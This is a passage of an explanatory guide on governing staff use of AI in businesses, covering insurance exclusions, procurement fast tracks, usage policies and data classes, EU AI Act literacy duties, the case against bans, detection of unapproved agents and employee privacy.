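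The exclusions matter less for the blinds company's wrong prices, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover purely financial losses anyway. Errors and omissions insurance, which covers losses from mistakes in a firm's services, is more likely to help. But the insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for these policies, which removes claims over almost any use of AI, even a failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. Similar exclusions were spreading through errors and omissions policies by November, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). A policy without an exclusion may still have a low limit for AI losses. A broker quoted in Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a reposted Financial Times article, said that a $5 million policy might pay only $25,000 for them.

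Insurers are reasonably worried about AI because, as Lyons points out, it can turn one mistake into thousands of identical claims, and they have few past losses to base prices on. Some see an opportunity and sell separate AI cover.

In 2025 Armilla, a start-up whose policies are backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, launched cover for chatbot errors. The policy paid only if the chatbot performed worse than the insurer initially expected, for example by giving correct answers 85% of the time after starting at 95%. Air Canada would have been covered only if its chatbot had deteriorated in this way. A price chatbot with a constant 1% error rate would never trigger a payment for its 40 wrong quotes a month. In January 2026 Armilla (2026) raised its maximum cover to $25 million and listed customers' financial losses from hallucinations and inaccuracies as covered. This sounds broader, but a buyer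 should ask whether a single ordinary error now triggers a payment.

Other products cover narrower risks. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, offers small firms cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims involving AI. The cover is sold through other insurers' policies and is subject to regulators' approval. HSB's examples include a leak after a shop employee installed a dishwasher using a chatbot's instructions, but HSB doesn't mention a customer's loss from a wrong price. McGee (2026) reports in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* that CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September 2026. AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, comes with Lloyd's insurance. Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that its promoters are aiming the certificate at procurement teams. A buyer would need to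 check whether the insurance pays the vendor or the vendor's customers.

Before launching the chatbot, the blinds company should ask its broker to say in writing whether its policies would pay if the chatbot misquoted a price, defamed a competitor or leaked a customer's address. It should ask again at each renewal, when insurers usually add exclusions.

### Tools the review never sees

Procurement review normally starts with a purchase, so it misses free tools such as chatbots, which employees can use without contacting the purchasing team. Paid tools can also cost too little to trigger a review. If a firm reviews only purchases above $5,000, the total spent on a $30 monthly subscription, charged to a company card, will stay below that threshold for more than thirteen years.

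Features that a supplier switches on by default bypass procurement review because the firm has already approved the product. Notice of the change goes to an IT administrator, who may not know that the sales team discusses confidential prices in that software, and it may leave little time to act, as Microsoft's did in July 2026. The firm has to make someone responsible for reading these notices and sending the important ones to a reviewer. It can also require a short form for any AI subscription, whatever its price, and ask suppliers at each renewal which AI features they have added.

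### Slow reviews and the fast track

A common objection is that slow reviews push staff towards the tools the review is supposed to prevent. A marketing assistant who needs a campaign by Friday won't wait six weeks for permission to use a free chatbot. The firm then has the same risk, but in an account it can't see, and the assistant has a reason to keep quiet about it. Some employees in Microsoft's British survey said they used consumer AI because they had no approved tool.

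Firms usually have a fast track for low-risk requests. The firm publishes a list of approved tools and uses that need no request, such as rewriting public text in its business account. It promises an answer within two working days for anything else that looks low-risk. If a reviewer can't decide in time, the employee may temporarily use the tool without customer data.

A fast track also saves reviewers' time. Suppose departments send in 15 requests a week and a full review takes eight hours. Fully reviewing them all takes 120 hours, the work of three full-time employees. If ten are low-risk and the fast track takes half an hour for each, the total drops to 45 hours, and reviewers can give the price chatbot its full review sooner.

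A fast track is weak in one respect, because it relies on employees' own descriptions. Someone in a hurry may write "drafting emails" on the form and leave out that the tool will read the whole mailbox. A reviewer can check what a few of the fast-tracked tools are connected to each month. Faster answers won't change the behavior of staff who prefer their own chatbot, so a fast track will probably reduce unapproved use without ending it, as approved assistants did at the Australian operators.

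## Usage policies, detection and whether staff comply

A fast track for approvals only works if employees know that it exists and which uses need approval. The firm's usage policy, its written rules on how staff may use AI at work, should explain both. Surveys suggest that many employees have no such policy or don't know whether they have one.

### What a usable policy contains

A salesperson with a deadline won't read twenty pages, so the rules for everyday work should fit on one or two. For the blinds company, they might look like this:

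| Part of the policy | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Approved tools | The firm's ChatGPT Business account; the note-taker in the meeting software, for internal meetings only |
| Forbidden uses | Ranking job applicants; promising refunds or discounts; putting anything except public text into a personal account |
| Disclosure | Tell clients if AI wrote part of a report they are paying for |
| Review before publication | The product manager checks every number in an advertisement against the product sheet |
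| New tools | Fill in the one-page form; low-risk requests get an answer within two working days |

The first row specifies an account because an employee who reads only "ChatGPT is approved" may log in to a personal account. The row on review specifies a person and a check because a rule that "a human must review all AI output" leaves it unclear whether the copywriter who asked for the text counts as that human.

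The policy also has to sort the firm's data into classes, with examples that staff will recognise from their own work.

| Class | Examples | Where staff may put it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Product descriptions, published prices | Any AI tool |
| Internal | Campaign plans, notes from team meetings | An approved business account |
| Personal | Customers' names and addresses, CVs | An approved business account, for tasks the policy lists |
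| Restricted | Passwords, bank details, health information, legal advice | No AI tool without written permission |

People disagree about what is sensitive, so the examples matter more than the names of the classes. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that some leaders at the Australian operators worried less about material that contained no customer data, though staff had uploaded engineering drawings and regulatory submissions. A sales team might similarly protect customers' addresses but paste each customer's discount into an AI tool. The rules should also cover what staff ask AI for. One Australian leader gave the example of an AI analysis that reveals what a colleague earns without breaking any access restriction.

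Consider again the sales assistant who has to write to 400 customers about their contracts. A vague rule would be "Use AI responsibly and do not share sensitive information." The assistant may reasonably think that an email address isn't sensitive and that using a chatbot isn't sharing. A precise rule for the same task might be:

> Draft renewal emails in the firm's ChatGPT Business account. You may enter the customer's name, product and renewal date. Leave out prices and any remarks from the customer record. Before you send an email, check the date and the offer against the record.

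The assistant can follow a rule written for a specific task without guessing, and a manager can tell whether the assistant did. But someone has to write a rule for each task and update it when the tools change. A firm could write rules for its ten most common tasks and set a default for the rest, such as using only public data until someone answers the employee's request.

Clear rules don't guarantee compliance. Bello and Hastings cite survey evidence that a majority of staff use unapproved tools despite knowing the policy.

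### Training and Article 4 of the AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required providers and deployers to address their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. Originally, they had to ensure "a sufficient level" of it, as best they could. The amended version, which took effect on July 27, 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), requires only "measures to support the development of AI literacy". The European Union explains in the amending regulation that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of firm and particularly burdened smaller ones.

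The duty applies to firms of every size, including those that only use a chatbot, and covers contractors who use AI on the firm's behalf. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says firms don't need a standard course, an outside certificate or an AI officer, and don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. But if someone suffers harm, poor AI literacy may count as a breach of the firm's duty of care. The regulator therefore recommends recording what the training covered, how long it lasted and who took part.

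The Bundesnetzagentur suggests three stages of training: the basics of data and AI, then the systems the firm uses, then training for particular roles. Role-specific training is probably the most useful for a business department. A sales team could spend half an hour looking for the false claims in three AI-written emails, and HR staff could practise deciding which parts of a CV they may enter into an AI tool.

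Training can also fail to address unapproved tools. Many of the Australian operators had mandatory courses on generative AI, and their leaders often thought education worked better than technical restrictions. But the courses mostly taught staff how to handle data and rarely mentioned such tools, so an employee could finish one without learning that personal accounts are not allowed.

### The argument against bans

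Many security specialists think that banning AI altogether makes a firm less safe. *The Shadow AI Catch-22* (2026), an article by DNV, which sells security services, predicts that firms that give staff simple, approved ways to use AI will have the fewest incidents. The argument has four premises: staff have strong reasons to use AI, a ban hides their use, hidden use is riskier than visible use, and approved tools replace hidden use.

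#### Staff have strong reasons to use AI

In Microsoft's British survey, 49% of respondents said they had used consumer AI assistants to write or answer messages at work. The company also estimates that AI saves UK employees 12 billion hours a year. That is hard to believe, because it comes to about 350 hours for each of the country's roughly 34 million workers, or nearly a day a week. Experiments with programmers have had more mixed results. Canale and Soulis cite one in which AI made a well-defined task 56% faster and another in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, though both used tools that are now old. The developers in the second experiment still believed that AI had sped them up, and people's beliefs about a tool determine whether they use it.

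*Shadow IT*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, observes that staff who use unapproved technology are rarely malicious and are normally struggling to finish a task with the tools they have. Some would presumably stop if their employer clearly told them to, since they may want a tool but not enough to risk a warning.

#### A ban hides their use

Several Australian leaders said that blocking AI on company computers would push staff to personal devices, where, as one put it, "we can't see it at all". Another said that employees can photograph their screens. But only one of the 27 operators reported no shadow AI, and it had blocked unapproved tools soon after ChatGPT became popular. Its leader credited the block. The interviews can't show whether the block worked or just hid the use from the leader, but an anonymous survey of the operator's staff might.

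#### Hidden use is riskier

At one operator, data loss prevention software, which detects confidential data leaving the firm, raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month that the firm could follow up. But the firm gets no alert when an employee types the same data into a phone.

However, a ban can also reduce how much data staff enter, because copying a customer list onto a phone is tedious. Suppose staff make 1,000 risky uploads a month, a ban cuts this to 200, and each hidden upload is three times as risky as a visible one. The total risk then falls by 40%. In this example, the ban would backfire only if hidden uploads were more than five times as risky. Each hidden upload is probably riskier than a visible one, but the argument that bans backfire also depends on most of the use continuing.

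#### Approved tools replace it

One Australian leader expected that "by giving people a common tool, they'll use shadow AI less". This is plausible, but Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed each organisation only once and didn't count unapproved use before and after it introduced an approved tool. Their interviews show that some unapproved use continues, but not how much the approved tools reduced it.

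A firm could measure this itself by giving one department an approved tool three months before another. If the sales team's visits to unapproved chatbots fall from 500 a week to 200 while marketing's stay at 500, the tool is the likely reason. An anonymous survey of both departments would help show whether staff had switched to using unapproved chatbots on their phones.

If all four premises are true, they count against a ban that leaves staff with no tool to use. They count much less against supplying a good tool first and then blocking the others, as some of the Australian operators did.

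### What the NCSC recommends

On September 7, 2026, the NCSC advised organisations to aim to reduce shadow AI rather than eliminate it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the agency, said organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". Chismon recommended clear guardrails and open discussion of the tools staff would like to use.

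The NCSC advised people to think carefully about which AI service they are using before they share data, but did not recommend that they stop using AI. It wants organisations to find out why staff choose unapproved tools and to provide secure alternatives. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* describes this advice as a call for a crackdown, but the passages it quotes are milder.

This is largely the agency's older advice applied to AI. In the NCSC blog post *Spotlight on shadow IT*, Simon B (2023) had already called technical controls only part of the solution. The NCSC took its figure for how common shadow AI is from Microsoft's survey, and the reported advice is based on expert judgement rather than a trial. But Chismon's point about blocking doesn't depend on a survey, because new AI services appear faster than anyone can add them to a blocklist.

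### Why bans fail in the bring-your-own-AI model

Bello and Hastings seem to offer numerical support for the case against bans. Their model, published in September 2026, has five levels of governance, from prohibition at the bottom to continuous monitoring at the top. They conclude that prohibition leaves risk close to what it would be with no effective governance.

The model counts how many of seven kinds of technical control a firm uses. Two of them are data loss prevention and a web gateway, which can block particular sites. The share in use, from 0 to 1, is the firm's coverage. The model then calculates a gap, the share of protection in existing AI frameworks that the firm can't enforce when employees use their own accounts:

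gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × coverage)

The starting gap of 0.77 depends on the assumption that only a quarter of the frameworks' protection still works for personal accounts. With all seven controls, the gap falls to 0.08.

Prohibition gets the worst score because the model defines it as a written ban with no technical controls. Its coverage is therefore zero, which makes its gap 0.77. Firms that ban AI often block AI websites too. If a firm adds only a web gateway, its coverage is one seventh and its gap drops to about 0.67, the same as at the model's second level. If it also adds data loss prevention, the gap drops to about 0.57.

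Bello and Hastings explain the result by saying that a ban doesn't address why staff want AI. That may be true, but the model doesn't include it. The model also doesn't account for how many employees obey, so a ban that everyone followed would score the same as one that everyone ignored. Bello and Hastings tested other values for their assumptions and the result went in the same direction every time, which they acknowledge is built into the equations. They describe the model as directional rather than empirical. It illustrates the view that a written ban needs technical support, but isn't evidence for it.

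### Bans on particular data or tasks

A narrow ban is easiest to defend where the harm happens as soon as someone enters the data, because checking the chatbot's answer afterwards wouldn't help. In United States v. Heppner (2026), a defendant had typed material about his legal strategy into a consumer AI assistant. The court ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the similar protection for documents prepared for a lawsuit covered it. An HR manager who pastes notes about a dispute with an employee into a personal chatbot could face the same argument from the employee's lawyers.

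Bello and Hastings also describe a US community bank where an employee used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank considered this serious enough to report to its investors in May 2026.

Narrow bans also avoid most of the argument against general ones. Staff can keep using AI for everything else, so they have less reason to hide it. They can also remember a list of five items. Software can enforce some of these bans, since it can recognise a Social Security number much more reliably than "sensitive information". The Australian operators disagreed about blocking AI in general, but all of them blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on government advice.

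The bank's case also shows how such bans fail. Blocking AI sites on company laptops doesn't stop staff from using personal devices, so it matters more who can export the customer file. The bank blocked unapproved AI sites and also tightened access to its data. Bans on tasks are harder to enforce than bans on data, because someone who asks a chatbot to summarise 300 CVs can easily then ask which 20 look best. A firm also needs a way to grant exceptions. Its payroll staff may have a good reason to process bank details with a tool that the security team has checked. Some of the Australian operators allow such exceptions if a named person formally accepts the risk.

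### Finding the tools in use

A firm can't tell whether staff follow its AI policy unless it knows which tools they use. An AI inventory lists each AI tool in use and its owner, purpose, data and permissions. The firm can start by asking departments what they use, then compare their answers with records it already has.

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expense records | Paid subscriptions and who claimed them | Free tools |
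| Sign-in logs | Tools that staff open with a work account, and often the access they granted | Personal accounts |
| Network data | Visits to known AI services, and how much data went there | Phones on mobile data, and many laptops outside the office |
| Browser data | AI websites and extensions, and with some software the pasted text | Desktop applications and other browsers |
| Device scans | Installed AI applications and some running agents | Personal devices, and agents that run in a supplier's cloud |

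Detection software usually works from a catalogue of known services. Microsoft's tool for finding cloud applications lists more than 31,000 and can't discover any others, according to Canale and Soulis. Network data shows that a laptop contacted OpenAI but not which program did so, and an AI model running on the laptop may not contact any outside service.

None of these sources shows what staff use a tool for. A log can show that someone in HR opened a chatbot 40 times in a week, but the company has to ask whether they were writing job advertisements or ranking applicants. Staff are more likely to answer honestly if they don't expect to lose the tool. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 unapproved systems that companies had found. The companies shut some down, replaced others, and kept the rest, with IT or the department managing them.

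### Detecting agents on laptops

Canale and Soulis argue that agents make such searches more urgent, because agents can create further unapproved tools. They describe the growth with an equation:

Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)Xₜ + ρAₜ

Here Xₜ is the number of unapproved tools in month t, and δ is the share that disappears each month because the firm removes them or staff abandon them. A fraction φ of the tools are agents or contain one, and each of these creates σ new tools a month. Aₜ employees use an unapproved agent, and each of them creates ρ tools a month. If σφ is larger than δ, the agents create tools faster than tools disappear, and the total grows exponentially.

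Suppose 5% of the tools disappear each month, while existing tools create new ones equal to 10% of the total. The total then grows by 5% a month and doubles in about 14 months, even if employees create nothing. If the firm removes more tools, so that 15% disappear each month, the total eventually stops growing, but it still settles at ten tools per employee if everyone uses an agent and creates one tool every two months.

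Canale and Soulis chose their numbers to illustrate the equation, and they know of no measurement of σ. They point out that a real firm would run out of useful tasks or attention. Tools that build more tools are also probably rare in sales or HR, since the Australian leaders reported no unapproved agents. Without such tools, the total levels off, as in the model's version for ordinary shadow IT.

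#### The test

Canale and Soulis also built Agent Detector, a free program that scans Windows computers for AI agents. It looks for software that keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands. Because much ordinary software does the same, the program also checks the remote service against a catalogue of known AI services, which has 184 entries.

They tested Agent Detector on one laptop with 12 artificial agents, which contacted real AI services but did no real work. They also ran nine harmless programs. Three of these were "behavioural twins", which ran the same code as an agent but contacted a non-AI service. They repeated the test five times and compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods.

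| Method | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour, narrow rule | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour, broad rule | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The table shows what each method did in most of the five runs. Agent Detector found two of its 12 agents in only three of those runs. When the researchers repeated the test with administrator rights, it found 11 agents.

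The perfect score is weak evidence of how well Agent Detector would work across a company. The test included so few agents that the true detection rate could be as low as 74%, even for programs just like these. The researchers had also corrected Agent Detector after seeing earlier versions fail on some of the same programs. They scanned within seconds of starting each agent, whereas a firm would scan once an hour. In a separate trial, 15 of 40 scans at random times found an agent that connected only from time to time. In general, Agent Detector misses agents that run briefly between scans, run in a separate environment on the computer, or use an AI service it can't identify.

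The comparison with the twins is more convincing, because a rule based only on behaviour can't distinguish two programs that behave identically. A firm should therefore ask a seller of "behavioural" AI detection how often its product flags ordinary software.

Agent Detector would also miss most of what business departments do with AI. It excludes browsers by design, so it wouldn't detect a marketing assistant who uses a personal account on ChatGPT's website. It also can't detect an HR officer's screening agent that runs in Microsoft's cloud. Sign-in logs and network data are a better place to start for these departments.

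#### Informing instead of blocking

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it leaves it running. The employee sees a window with the names of the tools, the firm's message and a link to its AI policy, and has to tick a box to close it. The window returns at every scan while the agent is there. Canale and Soulis give three reasons for not blocking the agent: blocking pushes people towards tools the firm can't see, most employees mean well and may not know the policy, and firms already have other software that can block.

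These are sensible reasons, but the researchers tested detection, not whether anyone changed their behaviour after seeing the window. They acknowledge that people may tire of it. Someone who closes it eight times a day will probably stop reading it, so a firm might show it once and then have a manager ask about the tool. Informing is also too weak a response when an agent is emailing customers or deleting records, and the firm should stop the agent first and explain afterwards.

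### Employees' privacy

A program that looks for unapproved AI also monitors employees. Even if it records only tool names, an hourly scan builds up a timeline of when each person works with an agent. According to Canale and Soulis, an employer usually relies on its legitimate interest in security to justify this monitoring under the GDPR. Consent is a poor basis, for the same reason as in hiring. The employer must collect only what it needs and tell staff what it collects. Canale and Soulis think a firm should assume it needs a formal assessment of the risks to staff before it scans every laptop every hour.

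Some countries require more. In France, a firm with at least fifty employees must inform and consult its works council, which represents the staff, before it introduces ways to monitor them. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive.

The hardest choice is whether to read what staff type. Software that reads prompts could catch a pasted customer list, which would not appear in a list of the tools staff use. It could also show a manager that an employee had asked a chatbot about an illness or how to complain about that manager. A reasonable compromise is to let software search for restricted data, such as bank details, and show a reviewer only the matching text. For everything else, weekly totals of each department's tool use are usually enough to decide which tools to buy or discuss.

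The firm should also set a date for deleting the records and forbid managers from using them to judge performance. Staff who expect their managers to read every prompt have the same reason as staff under a ban to switch to their phones, so intrusive monitoring may leave the firm knowing less about how they use AI.

### Who decides inside the firm

Suppose the marketing team wants a tool that summarises customer complaints. If a central team from IT, security and legal makes every decision, the same rules apply to everyone and the firm can negotiate one contract. But that team handles many requests and can't easily tell a good summary from a bad one.

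The head of marketing can judge an AI tool and could decide on it the same day. However, marketing would get most of the benefit, while the whole firm would pay for a data breach or a fine. The head of marketing may also not know that sales bought a similar tool last month.

Most firms will do better if the central team and the departments share the decision. The central team approves tools, sets the data classes and forbids certain uses, and each department decides what to do within those limits. High-risk uses, such as quoting prices or ranking applicants, need approval from both. One of the Australian operators already gives its units some discretion, and another asks department leaders to talk to their own teams about unapproved use. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues didn't compare the results of different arrangements, so the case for sharing depends on who has the relevant knowledge.

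Shared decisions can go wrong when each side assumes that the other has checked. The security team may approve the complaints tool because its data terms are good, while marketing takes the approval to mean that the summaries are accurate. The inventory should record who checked what, and who has the final say if the two sides disagree. For high-risk uses, the final say should belong to someone responsible for the whole firm, such as the chief operating officer, because a sales director with a quarterly target has a reason to approve them.
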